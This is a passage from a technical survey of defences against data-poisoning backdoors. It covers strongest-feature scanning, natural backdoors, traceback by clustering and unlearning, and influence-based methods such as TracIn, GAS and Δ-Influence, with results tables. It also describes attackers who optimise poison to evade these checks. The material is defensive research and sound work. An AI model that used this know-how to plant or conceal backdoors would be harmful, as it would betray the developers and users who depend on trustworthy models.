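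Khaddaj and colleagues prove that, among all groups of size *p*, the one with the highest value is exactly the poison, provided that the backdoor's lead over every other feature is more than twice the error of the estimates. The proof does not cover the method they use in practice, because the defender does not know *p* and no known algorithm can find the best group efficiently in general. Their method starts from a random group and keeps swapping a member for a non-member as long as this raises the value. They repeat this from 1,000 random starts for each of ten group sizes between 10 and 5,120, and give high scores to the examples that appear most often in the resulting groups. The defender then usually deletes the top-scoring 10% of the data and retrains.

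The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded after each method cleaned CIFAR-10. The four dirty-label tests use two triggers at two poisoning rates. In tests 5 and 6, the attacker also made small changes to the images before adding the trigger.

| Test | Poison | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Spectral signatures | Jin and colleagues | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
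| 1 | Dirty-label, 1.5% | 87.9 | 88.3 | 87.7 | 73.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 2 | Dirty-label, 5% | 96.4 | 96.3 | – | 95.4 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | Dirty-label, 1.5% | 50.5 | 51.3 | 55.7 | 10.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | Dirty-label, 5% | 99.2 | 99.0 | – | 95.9 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 5 | Clean-label, changed images, 1.5% | 15.7 | 5.4 | 7.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 6 | Clean-label, changed images, 5% | 58.6 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
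| 7 | Clean-label, trigger only, 5% | 26.1 | 23.6 | 18.5 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 3.6 |
| 8 | Clean-label, trigger only, 10% | 50.6 | 44.8 | 44.1 | 24.7 | 26.1 | 3.4 |

The strongest-feature method kept attack success below 4% in every test. In the first six, however, the method of Jin and colleagues did slightly better and reduced ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point, compared with 1.6 to 3.3 points for the strongest-feature method. The strongest-feature method was clearly better only in tests 7 and 8, where the clean-label poison violated the assumption that Jin and colleagues make.

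Spectral signatures did much worse on dirty-label poison in the tests by Khaddaj and colleagues than in those by Tran and colleagues, where the backdoor disappeared after retraining. Khaddaj and colleagues reimplemented the method and used a different network and different triggers, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

In the second test, the strongest-feature assumption failed at first. Each random half of the data contained about 1,250 poison images, enough for the network to learn the trigger fully. Adding one more image made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Even when the true poison group was known, the estimates ranked a random poison image above a random clean one only 60.9% of the time. With subsets of 30% of the data instead of half, this rose to 99.3%, the result shown in the table. A real defender does not know which images are poison, so they could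 not have seen that the subsets were too large.

Every dataset has a strongest feature, so this method also deletes data when there is no poison. Pichler and colleagues complain that almost all work on backdoor defences tests only poisoned models and does not report the false alarm rate on clean ones.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 publicly available models for triggers and found 315, although none of the models was known to have been poisoned. For example, adding the word "tomatoes" to a film review reversed one classifier's output on 90% of test reviews. A patch covering 0.9% of an image made an ImageNet classifier assign 94% of 50,000 test images to a single class. Three existing scanners found only 24, 53 and 65 of these natural backdoors, all of them patches, which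 illustrates how much a scan can miss if it relies on the trigger being small.

The main cause seems to be the training data. Tao and colleagues built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models and tried them on five others with different architectures. Most of the triggers still worked more than 70% of the time.

Tao and colleagues also tested whether activation clustering could detect these backdoors. For each label, they took clean images, added images with a natural trigger, and computed the silhouette score, which should rise when a second group is present. Instead, the scores of the mixed sets overlapped with those of the clean sets, and many clean sets scored higher. They explain that natural triggers use features the model has learned in the ordinary way, so the images with triggers do not form a separate group. Because the test used images given to a finished model rather than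 training examples, it shows that activation clustering can miss a working backdoor, but not how the method would treat the training examples behind it. Many of these triggers may have no such examples, since a computer search produced the patterns and no training image need contain them.

Other natural backdoors do correspond to identifiable training examples. When Huang and colleagues ran their scan on the web dataset without adding any poison, the highest-scoring images included near-identical pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption. There were 798 of them, about 0.03% of the dataset. Trigger inversion on their own model then recovered a cake-like pattern that worked on 92% of test images. A pattern recovered from a public model trained on a larger web dataset worked on 99%.

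Huang and colleagues take this to confirm that the cake pictures created an unintentional backdoor. But Tao and colleagues' findings suggest that researchers can recover effective triggers from most ordinary models, so a working pattern alone is weak evidence that these pictures caused it. Retraining without the 798 images would be a stronger test. A developer who only wants a clean dataset can delete the images without knowing how they got there.

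### What an observed failure adds

Traceback avoids much of this difficulty because it starts from an output that somebody has already judged to be wrong. If a model calls a dog in a hat a cat, the judgement that the animal is a dog comes from outside the dataset, and a scan lacks that kind of information. The defender does not need to assume that the trigger is small or the strongest feature in the data.

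In Pichler and colleagues' terms, a defender who knew the distributions of both clean and poison examples could tell them apart with an ordinary statistical test. An input that caused a failure gives the defender one sample of the attacker's inputs, which is much less than the full distribution but more than a scan has.

More failures could reveal the whole trigger rule. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers backdoors that an attacker teaches to a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Suppose a defender has full access to the model and as many labelled inputs, with and without the trigger, as the attacker used. The defender can then learn the rule as accurately as the model did by running the attacker's training procedure on these inputs.

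Kaneko tested this on four language models with triggers based on sentence structure, writing style or word patterns. With 10,000 trigger examples, the defender's accuracy was within two percentage points of the attacker's for all three trigger types. In a separate test with number sequences, neither side did better than chance with ten trigger examples. A defender is therefore unlikely to learn a complicated rule from one failure, but may not need the rule to find the examples that caused the failure.

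An observed failure does not show that anyone planted the examples responsible for it. Traceback from the dog in a hat may lead to a set of cats in hats, which either an attacker or ordinary cat owners could have supplied. The failed input and the responsible examples would be identical in both cases, so the indistinguishability argument applies again. Deciding whether the failure came from poison requires a further assumption or outside evidence, such as provenance records.

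## Traceback by clustering and elimination

Shan and colleagues use elimination to find the poisoned examples that caused a failure. They start by treating the whole training set as suspect, then find a large group of examples that the observed failure does not depend on and discard it. They repeat this until they can discard nothing more, and treat whatever is left as the poison.

The defender needs at least one input that the model misclassified, the wrong label the model gave it, the model itself, the code and settings used to train the model, and the full training set. The defender does not need to know the type of attack or the amount of poison, but the method assumes that poison makes up no more than half of the training data.

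### Why the method searches for groups

A more obvious approach is to measure how much each training example contributed to the failure and select the largest contributors. The influence function, a tool from statistics, estimates how a model's output would change if one training example were missing. When Shan and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor, precision and recall were both below 69%. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics cards.

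They say the accuracy is poor because a backdoor works only when there are enough poisoned images. When thousands of images carry the trigger, each one adds very little, so removing any one of them changes almost nothing. Khaddaj and colleagues had the same problem when their training subsets contained so much poison that one more image made no difference.

Testing every possible group of examples is also infeasible, because the number of groups doubles with each additional example. Elimination avoids both problems because the defender only has to determine whether the model would still make the same mistake without a given large group of examples, not how much each example contributed.

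### The steps of one pass

Each pass has four steps:

1. Compute a gradient for every example still under suspicion.
2. Use *k*-means to split these examples into two clusters according to their gradients.
3. For each cluster, fine-tune a copy of the model so that it forgets the cluster.
4. Run the copy on the failed input. If it is at least as confident in the wrong label as the original model was, discard the cluster as innocent.

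The next pass works on the examples that remain. The loop stops when the defender can discard neither cluster.

**The gradient.** A gradient shows how a model's loss responds to a small change in each of its weights. Shan and colleagues measure the loss against an artificial label *u*, which gives every class the same probability and stands for having learned nothing. For a training example *x*, they compute

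g(x) = ∇_θ ℓ(F(x), u),

where F is the trained model, θ the weights of its last layer, and ℓ the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for training classifiers. They expect poison and clean examples to have different gradients because forgetting them affects the model differently. Forgetting poison should move the weights towards values at which the attack no longer works, while forgetting clean data should move them back towards their random starting point.

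For the last layer, the gradient has a simple form. Leaving out the layer's constant terms, it is

g(x) = (p(x) − u) h(x)ᵀ,

where p(x) is the list of probabilities that the model gives to the classes and h(x) is the representation that enters the last layer. Take a plane with a trigger that the model has learned to call a bird. Its gradient differs from that of an ordinary plane because the model's prediction is different, and from that of a real bird because the representation is different.

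Among images that the model confidently assigns to the same class, the distance between two gradients is proportional to the distance between the two representations. Within a class, the method therefore uses much the same information as activation clustering. Its main advantage is probably that the defender can test each cluster against a known failure instead of relying on a rule about cluster sizes or silhouette scores.

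**Forgetting a cluster.** The most direct way to find out how the model would behave without a cluster D₁ is to retrain it on the other examples, but this would take a full training run for every cluster in every pass. Shan and colleagues instead start from the existing model and fine-tune it to minimise

Σ ℓ(F(x), u) over the examples in D₁ + Σ ℓ(F(x), y) over all other training examples,

where *y* is an example's given label. The first sum pushes the model towards equal probabilities on the cluster, and the second keeps it accurate on everything else. "All other training examples" includes those from clusters that the defender discarded in earlier passes.

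Researchers had already developed unlearning methods to comply with privacy laws that let people ask a company to remove their data from a model. Those methods have mathematical guarantees, but they are slow and get worse as the number of examples to remove grows. This is a problem for traceback, where a single cluster can hold much of the dataset.

**The responsibility condition.** Let F⁻ be the fine-tuned copy, x_a the failed input and y_a the wrong label. The defender treats the cluster as innocent if

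ℓ(F(x_a), y_a) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x_a), y_a).

The condition is met if the loss on the wrong label does not rise when a copy of the model forgets the cluster. It does not depend on how well the copy still classifies ordinary inputs.

### One pass with the reported losses

Shan and colleagues report the average losses for BadNets on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training data poisoned. When the target is a single label, cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives that label, so we can convert each loss into a probability.

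| Model | Loss on the wrong label | Probability of the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.09 | 91% |
| After forgetting an innocent cluster | 0.02 | 98% |
| After forgetting a poison cluster | 6.91 | 0.1% |

Suppose the first split produces one cluster of clean images and another that contains all the poison and some clean images. Forgetting the clean cluster lowers the loss from 0.09 to 0.02, so the defender discards it. Forgetting the other cluster raises the loss to about 6.91, so the defender still suspects it and splits it again in the next pass. On this task, the loop took 3.2 passes on average.

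A model that had learned nothing would give each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, which corresponds to a loss of 2.30. After the model forgets the poison, its loss on the failed image is far higher, more than uncertainty alone would produce. The model has therefore most likely gone back to classifying the image correctly.

Near the end, only poison is left, but *k*-means still splits it in two. If the defender retrained the model without one half, the other half might be enough to teach it the backdoor. The loss would then hardly change, and the defender could mistake the removed poison for clean data and rule it out.

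Unlearning examples by fine-tuning makes it less likely that part of the poison will be wrongly cleared, because it removes the examples' influence and also trains the model to give no particular label to similar inputs. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama et al., 2024) analyses this effect for an idealised model and a trigger that never occurs in clean data. By its formula, unlearning half of the poison in a ten-class problem lowers the probability of the wrong label from 100% to 55%, which is enough to keep that half marked as possible poison.

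### The theorem behind the condition

Forgetting clean data can make the model more confident in its mistake because the poison then makes up a larger share of what is left. Shan and colleagues express this as a theorem. Suppose that a share α of the training data is clean, and that removing a cluster changes this share to α⁻. Let F and F⁻ be the best possible classifiers for the data before and after the removal, and let L_p be the average loss on the attacker's inputs, measured against the label the attacker wants. Then

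(α − α⁻)(L_p(F) − L_p(F⁻)) ≥ 0.

If the loss on the attacker's inputs falls, the second factor is positive, so α⁻ is at most α. The remaining data therefore contain at least as high a share of poison as the full dataset did, and the removed cluster's share was no higher than the full dataset's.

The proof uses only the fact that each classifier is the best for its own data. F does at least as well as F⁻ on the original mixture, and F⁻ does at least as well as F on the new one. If we multiply the first inequality by α⁻ and the second by α, then add them, the losses on clean inputs cancel and we get the result above.

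No real training procedure finds the best possible classifier for the true distribution of the data. Shan and colleagues therefore add a version for models trained by gradient descent on a finite dataset, with a margin of error that depends on the size of the dataset. This version assumes that the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley, but the loss of a deep neural network is not convex. The margin also depends on α and α⁻, which the defender does not know.

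Even under ideal conditions, the theorem guarantees less than the method needs. A discarded cluster can still contain poison, as long as poison is no more common there than in the whole dataset. The theorem is also about the average over all the attacker's inputs, while the defender usually has only one of those inputs.

Shan and colleagues state the theorem to cover a loss that stays exactly the same as well, but the inequality then holds whatever happens to the share of poison. This gap matters for backdoors because, if the trigger never appears in clean data, an ideal classifier can learn the backdoor perfectly from almost any mixture, and removing clean data does not change the loss. The theorem makes the condition plausible, but the evidence that it works is experimental. In the nine main tasks described below, the discarded clusters held between 0.1% and 3.2% of the poison on average.

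### Accuracy on six attacks

Shan and colleagues tested six attacks on five datasets. Three use dirty-label poison:

- BadNets, with a yellow square as the trigger.
- Trojan, which uses a trigger that the attacker has optimised to make the attack more effective.
- A physical backdoor in face recognition, where the trigger is a pair of real eyeglasses that people wore when they were photographed.

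The other three use clean-label poison. Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew are triggerless attacks. Bullseye Polytope surrounds the target's representation with those of the poison, and Witches' Brew makes the poison's gradients point the same way as the target's. The malware backdoor makes a classifier label malware as harmless when 128 of its features have particular values.

The researchers combined the attacks and datasets into nine tasks and traced 1,000 failures in each, one at a time. In the dirty-label tasks, the failures came from ten versions of the attack with different target labels. VGGFace and Wenger Face contain photographs of faces, and EMBER contains features of Windows program files.

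| Attack | Dataset | Training examples | Poisoning rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| BadNets | ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 10% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Trojan | VGGFace | 2,622,000 | 10% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Physical backdoor | Wenger Face | 762 | 10% | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.01% | 98.4% | 96.8% |
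| Bullseye Polytope | ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 0.01% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1% | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Witches' Brew | ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 1% | 99.1% | 97.9% |
| Malware backdoor | EMBER | 600,000 | 1% | 99.2% | 98.2% |

In the first row, the method finds about 4,945 of 5,000 poison images and wrongly flags about 25 clean ones, or roughly one in 1,800. That false-positive rate is well below the one in a thousand that a scan needed for 90% precision in the earlier example with 500 planted planes. None of the scanning methods that Shan and colleagues adapted for comparison matched the traceback figures on any task.

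The result for Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10 is the most striking, because a poisoning rate of 0.01% amounts to five images in 50,000. If the method flagged one clean image along with the five poisoned ones, its precision would fall to 83%. To average 98.4% precision, it must have flagged no clean images in about nine runs out of ten.

Clean-label poison still took more work to isolate. The gradients of dirty-label poison form a distinct group, but those of Bullseye Polytope, a clean-label attack, lie in the gaps between groups of clean images. On CIFAR-10, the loop needed 10.7 passes on average for this attack. The change in loss nevertheless clearly distinguished poison clusters from innocent ones. From 0.61, the loss fell to 0.39 when the model unlearned an innocent cluster and rose to 8.81 when it unlearned a poison cluster.

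### Why the method misses some poison

Recall was lowest for the physical backdoor and the two triggerless attacks. Shan and colleagues suspected that the missed poison had contributed little to the failure. To test this for the physical backdoor, they removed only the poison images that traceback had missed and ran the attack again. Its success rate fell by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they removed the same number of poison images at random. Traceback had missed an average of only about two of the roughly 76 poison images in the dataset, but the difference supports their explanation.

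A test of the same idea on the Bullseye Polytope attack varied how much the attacker could alter each image. Larger alterations bring the poisoned images closer to the position in representation space that the attack requires, so more of them are effective.

| Largest change allowed to any pixel | Attack success | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29.2% | 99.4% | 94.9% |
| 3% | 86.1% | 98.4% | 96.8% |
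| 5% | 93.7% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| 9% | 97.6% | 99.1% | 99.4% |

Recall rises with the strength of the attack, while precision hardly changes. Missing weak poison does little harm to a repair, but a supplier whose poisoned examples were all ineffective could go undetected.

### False alarms when classes differ in size

A cluster stays under suspicion if forgetting it raises the loss even slightly, which can happen with clean examples too. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, ran the method on 20,431 CIFAR-10 images with classes of very different sizes. They put a trigger on 10% of the images and used one of the larger classes as the target label.

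The method found all the poison but also flagged 18.9% of the clean images. With 10% poison, its precision was about 37%, far below anything Shan and colleagues reported. It probably flagged so many clean images because ordinary examples of a large class also make the model more likely to predict that class, so forgetting them lowers its confidence in the wrong label.

Jia and colleagues reduce these false alarms by adding a second input, such as random noise, and giving it the same wrong label. Ordinary examples of the target class push the model towards that label on both inputs, while poison does so mainly on the input the model originally misclassified. Their method, which scores each example's influence on both inputs, flagged 0.8% of the clean images and missed 0.5% of the poison.

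### Attackers who know the method

Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the training data, the model's architecture and the details of the traceback method, and who designed their poison to evade it. The paper gives full results for Trojan on VGGFace and Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10. Against the attacks that still worked at least some of the time, the traceback method's lowest precision was 94.1% and its lowest recall was 94.8%.

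Evasion also made the attacks much weaker. Attack success fell from 99.8% to 21.0% in the case with the lowest precision, and from 86.1% to 19.7% in the case with the lowest recall. When attackers could poison up to half of the training data, precision stayed above 95% and recall above 92%. Shan and colleagues say precision and recall never dropped by as much as 4%, but their detailed results include a drop in precision from 99.8% to 94.1%.

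Rose and colleagues later designed stronger attacks on unlearning and tested them against a simpler form of traceback. This method unlearns each contributor's data in turn and ranks the contributors by the effect on the failure. With one malicious contributor among ten, the ranking scored a perfect 1.00 on an ordinary BadNets attack but only 0.32 on the most damaging of the new attacks. A random ranking would score about 0.29.

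These attacks exploit the test's unreliability when unlearning poison affects the loss in much the same way as unlearning clean data. Rose and colleagues did not run the full loop of clustering and elimination against these attacks. But the loop uses the same kind of unlearning, so the earlier results are weak evidence that it would withstand such an attacker.

### Telling poisoning from other errors

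A wrong output may be an ordinary error or the result of a test-time attack, in which somebody alters an input to fool a model trained on clean data. Shan and colleagues use the first pass of the loop to rule out both. A defender who cannot discard either cluster concludes that poison did not cause the failure and stops.

The reasoning is that ordinary errors and test-time attacks depend on the exact position of the model's decision boundaries, which large parts of the training data help determine. Forgetting either cluster shifts these boundaries and affects the mistake. A failure caused by poison depends on far fewer examples, so the model can forget a large cluster of clean data and still make the same mistake.

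Shan and colleagues tested the method on failures that poison did not cause. They used four test-time attacks, two with full access to the model and two that could only send it inputs and observe the outputs. For each of the five datasets, they collected 100 failures from each attack and 100 ordinary errors. The method correctly attributed all 2,500 failures to causes other than poison.

Zero false positives among 500 ordinary errors is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%. At that rate, the 770 errors the poisoned CIFAR-10 network made on 10,000 clean images could lead to up to about five false alarms.

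The opposite mistake, dismissing a real case of poisoning, also seems to be rare. If the first pass had cleared neither cluster, the whole training set would have remained suspect, and precision for that failure could not have exceeded 10%. The average precision implies that this happened in fewer than 2% of the failures in each of the nine tasks.

The test still cannot establish that anyone acted maliciously. It would probably attribute the failure on the dog in a hat to poison even if honest owners had supplied the cats in hats, because that failure also depends on a small group of examples. Shan and colleagues also warn that an attacker could craft a failure that implicates an innocent supplier.

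Jia and colleagues propose a different check for federated learning. They compare the contributors' influence on the failed input with their influence on a random one, and rule out poisoning if the two are similar. The check correctly identified 48 of 50 failures caused by poison and 49 of 50 other errors.

### Later variants

Rose and colleagues adapted traceback to a setting where organisations train a model together and use cryptography to keep their data private. Clustering works poorly in this setting because every pass would have to process the entire dataset to avoid revealing anything about it. Their system instead scores each training example by comparing its gradient with that of the failed input, then combines each contributor's highest scores, so it can identify a contributor without exposing individual examples. In tests with ordinary BadNets attacks and ten contributors, it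 identified at least 95% of the malicious contributors and wrongly flagged at most 0.02% of the honest ones.

For a single known type of attack, a simpler method may be enough. *PIFC-CLD* (Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues) clusters the representations of training images and flags those closest to the failed input, without unlearning. Against Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10, this gave 99% precision and 95% recall, close to the results of Shan and colleagues. The method suits this attack because Bullseye Polytope places its poison around the target, which a dirty-label backdoor does not have to do. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) extends traceback to language models that complete code.

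## Traceback by influence on the failed prediction

Influence methods score each training example by its estimated contribution to the failed prediction and flag the highest-scoring examples, whereas clustering and elimination evaluates large groups of examples. Shan and colleagues got poor results when they tried this scoring approach with the influence function. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that much of the trouble comes from a weakness in the scores, which a small change to the formula largely removes.

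### Estimating the effect of leaving an example out

A developer could measure the effect of leaving out one training example by retraining without it, but doing this for every training image in CIFAR-10 would take 50,000 runs. Influence methods instead estimate this effect from gradients.

Koh and Liang (2017) brought the influence function from statistics into machine learning. Write *z*ᵢ for a training example with its given label, and *ẑ* for the failed input with the wrong label the model gave it. The influence of one on the other is approximately

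I(zᵢ, ẑ) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(ẑ; θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ; θ).

Here *n* is the number of training examples, θ stands for the weights of the finished model, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes the curvature of the loss around the final weights.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. At the end of training, the gradients of all the examples should cancel out. Leaving out *z*ᵢ upsets this balance and moves the minimum by roughly (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ). Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the failed input gives the change in the loss on the wrong label. A positive score means that the wrong label would have been less likely without *z*ᵢ, so *z*ᵢ supports the failure.

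The influence function uses only the finished model, but computing it requires the inverse of the Hessian. For a network with ten million weights, the Hessian has 10¹⁴ entries, so software has to approximate it. The formula also assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it, and neither assumption holds for a typical deep network.

TracIn, by Pruthi and colleagues (2020), follows the training run instead. Whenever training takes a step on *z*ᵢ, the loss on the failed input goes up or down a little, and TracIn adds up these changes. The most accurate version in Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests works from checkpoints, copies of the weights that the developer saved during training:

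TracIn(zᵢ, ẑ) = Σₜ (ηₜ/b) ⟨∇L(zᵢ; θₜ), ∇L(ẑ; θₜ)⟩.

The sum runs over the checkpoints. At checkpoint *t*, θₜ is the set of weights and ηₜ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The number of examples per step is *b*. The angle brackets denote the inner product of two gradients, which is positive when a step that lowers the loss on *z*ᵢ also lowers it on *ẑ*. TracIn needs no Hessian, but a developer who kept only the finished model cannot use it.

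Another version of TracIn counts an example only at the steps where training used it. This reflects the training run more closely, but it makes the scores depend on the order of the data. Hammoudeh and Lowd saw the median loss of planted examples vary by seven orders of magnitude within a single pass through the data, so two identical images could get very different scores because one came up earlier. The checkpoint version avoids this by scoring all examples at the same points in training.

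### Why well-learned poison scores low

Both formulas multiply by the gradient of the training example, and that gradient is tiny once the model has learned the example well. For the last layer, this gradient has the same form as the one in clustering and elimination, but with the example's given label in place of the artificial label *u*:

∇L(zᵢ) = (p(xᵢ) − yᵢ) h(xᵢ)ᵀ,

where p(xᵢ) and h(xᵢ) are again the class probabilities and the representation, and yᵢ has a 1 for the given label and 0 for every other class. If the model gives the label a probability of 99.9%, no entry in the first factor exceeds 0.001. Clustering and elimination does not have this problem, because a confident prediction is always far from the equal probabilities in *u*.

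Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. They prove that when a model has a single output and uses a common type of loss, such as the logistic loss, an example with a lower loss always has a smaller gradient with respect to that output. The pattern generally holds with several classes, but there are exceptions.

The penalty on low-loss examples affects poison more than most data. The examples in an attack all teach the network the same simple rule, so each one makes the others easier to fit, and their losses often fall early in training and stay very low. The influence function uses only the finished model, when these losses have already fallen. TracIn also uses earlier checkpoints, where the poison may still have a sizeable loss, which probably explains why it did better in most of Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests.

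For example, a failed input might have a gradient of length 1. One training example is poison that the model has learned almost perfectly, with a gradient of length 0.01. Another is an unrelated image that the model fits poorly, with a gradient of length 10. The cosine similarity between two gradients is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The failed input's gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the poison's gradient and 0.1 with the unrelated image's gradient.

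The inner product is the product of the two lengths and the cosine similarity. The poison scores 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, and the unrelated image scores 10 × 0.1 = 1, or 111 times as much. If the defender first scales every gradient to length 1, the scores become 0.9 and 0.1, and the poison ranks first.

### Gradient aggregated similarity

Applying this correction to the checkpoint version of TracIn gives gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS:

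GAS(zᵢ, ẑ) = Σₜ (ηₜ/b) ⟨∇L(zᵢ; θₜ), ∇L(ẑ; θₜ)⟩ / (‖∇L(zᵢ; θₜ)‖ ‖∇L(ẑ; θₜ)‖).

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, so GAS adds up how closely their directions matched over the course of training. Dividing by the length of the failed input's gradient also matters, because that length tends to be greatest at checkpoints early in training and at those where the model was predicting another label. Without the division, those checkpoints would dominate the sum.

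Because of the scaling, a GAS score no longer estimates how much the output would change without the example, so it is useful only for ranking.

Hammoudeh and Lowd first tried GAS on a problem they had made unrealistically easy. They trained networks to tell frogs from airplanes using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and added 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST labelled "airplane" to the training data. Networks trained without the zeros split MNIST digits almost evenly between the two classes, while those trained with them classified every new zero as an airplane, so the 150 images were clearly responsible.

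The researchers then took a new zero as the failed input and ranked all the training images by influence, repeating this for 30 networks. None of the existing methods consistently put zeros among the top five. The influence function gave its highest scores to frogs, which carry the opposite label. After scaling, every method's top five were consistently zeros, and GAS gave the best ranking overall.

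They then tested four published attacks. The speech backdoor makes a model classify a spoken digit as the next one up when the recording starts with a short burst of white noise. The image backdoor's trigger is one altered pixel, four altered pixels or a faint noise pattern. The other two are triggerless. One makes a text classifier misclassify a chosen film review, and the other surrounds the representation of a chosen image with clean-label poison, much as Bullseye Polytope does.

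The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision going down the ranking until all the poison has been found. A score of 1 means every poison example ranks above every clean one, and a random ranking scores about the poisoning rate. The figures are averages over the variants of each attack.

| Attack | Poison examples | Training examples | Influence function | TracIn | GAS |
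|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 21–28 per digit | about 3,000 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Image backdoor | 150 | 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Triggerless, text | 50 | about 67,000 | below 0.01 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Triggerless, images | 50 | 25,000 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

A variant scales the gradient of each layer separately, for cases where a few weights dominate the gradient. In one pair of backdoored networks, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the weights but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length. The variant did better on the image backdoor (0.95) and worse on the triggerless image attack (0.85).

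A ranking alone does not determine how many examples to delete. Hammoudeh and Lowd measure how far each score lies above the median, in units of the scores' typical spread, and delete the examples beyond a cut-off. They use the median because a group of very high scores would distort an average. After deleting the examples, they retrain the model and repeat the process until it no longer gives the failed input the wrong label.

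On average, the loop removed between 65% and 99.6% of the poison and at most 0.5% of the clean data. These averages imply a precision of about 70% to 90%. Recall was lowest for the triggerless image attack, where the failure disappeared after the loop had removed about 33 of the 50 poison images. The loop stops once the prediction is repaired, so the remaining poison stays in the data, and the traceback could miss a supplier whose examples would have come next in the ranking.

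### Where GAS breaks

The method assumes that the poison is a small number of examples with unusually high influence on the failure. Hammoudeh and Lowd name three cases in which the method can fail. An attack that needs only a handful of examples may not stand out. An attack that makes up a large share of the data, say 10%, is too common to count as an outlier. An attacker might also find poison that works without looking more influential than clean data. Clustering and elimination does not have the second weakness, since Shan and colleagues tested most of their backdoors at a 10% poisoning rate.

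Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the last possibility by changing the triggerless image attack so that it also minimised an estimate of the poison's GAS score. The ranking score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. When they gave evasion ten times as much weight, the attack succeeded only 4.8% of the time. Poison has to push the weights in the direction that causes the failure, and GAS measures this push, so an attacker cannot easily lower the score without weakening the attack.

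However, memory limited the test. Optimising against GAS took at least 12 times as much memory as the ordinary attack, so the simulated attacker had only four stand-in models to practise on. With so few, attack success was down from 77.9% to 64.3% even before the attacker tried to evade GAS. An attacker with better hardware might do more damage.

GAS also needs the failed prediction as an input, although Hammoudeh and Lowd have a way to use GAS when nobody has noticed a failure.

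### Changing the failed input

In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) keep the ordinary influence function and change the failed input instead. They reason that poison supports one combination, the attacker's label on an input that carries the trigger. If the defender breaks up this combination, the poison's influence should drop sharply, while the influence of clean examples should change little or in no consistent direction.

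The method has five steps:

1. Compute the influence of every training example on the failed input with its wrong label.
2. Make several altered copies of the failed input. Each copy gets a random new label and a standard distortion, such as blurring, rotation or a change of colours.
3. Compute the influence of every training example on each copy.
4. For each training example *i* and copy *j*, subtract the original influence from the new one to get the change, ΔInfl(i, j).
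5. Flag the example if this change falls below a threshold τ for nearly all the copies.

Li and colleagues usually allow one exception in the last step and start with a threshold τ of zero, where only the sign of the change matters. This avoids the low-loss penalty differently from GAS. A poison example with a tiny gradient will show only tiny changes, but they still count if they are all negative.

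Like the correction by Jia and colleagues, Δ-Influence compares the failed prediction with another one. Jia and colleagues used random noise with the same wrong label, so that they could discount ordinary examples of the target class. Δ-Influence changes the label as well as the image.

The researchers ran an ablation, switching off one part of the method at a time to see what each contributes. They used three attacks: BadNets, the clean-label attack Witches' Brew, and a frequency trigger, a faint pattern spread over the whole image. Each attack poisoned 500 images in CIFAR-10. In CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images in 100 classes, BadNets poisoned 350 and the other two poisoned 125 each. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

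| Dataset and attack | Ordinary influence | New label only | Distorted image only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, frequency trigger | 2.9% / 100% | 6.3% / 100% | 28.9% / 26.4% | 13.3% / 100% |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 0.8% / 17.4% | 1.2% / 24.2% | 2.7% / 13.2% | 3.3% / 19.4% |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 2.8% / 67.1% | 4.0% / 97.5% | 14.4% / 68.9% | 17.6% / 99.1% |
| CIFAR-100, frequency trigger | 0.9% / 96.8% | 1.1% / 100% | 0.6% / 62.4% | 2.9% / 100% |
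| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 0.4% / 47.2% | 0.8% / 73.6% | 0.3% / 40.8% | 2.1% / 62.4% |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | 3.2% / 70.0% | 3.1% / 99.1% | 7.6% / 50.6% | 37.3% / 96.9% |

The method's ability to find the poison comes mostly from the new label. Distorting the image alone misses much of the poison, probably because the poison still supports the wrong label on a blurred or rotated picture. But changing only the label also lowers the influence of many clean images, since any ordinary bird image supports the label "bird" to some extent. Adding the distortions makes the changes for clean images less consistent, so fewer clean images lose influence under nearly every copy.

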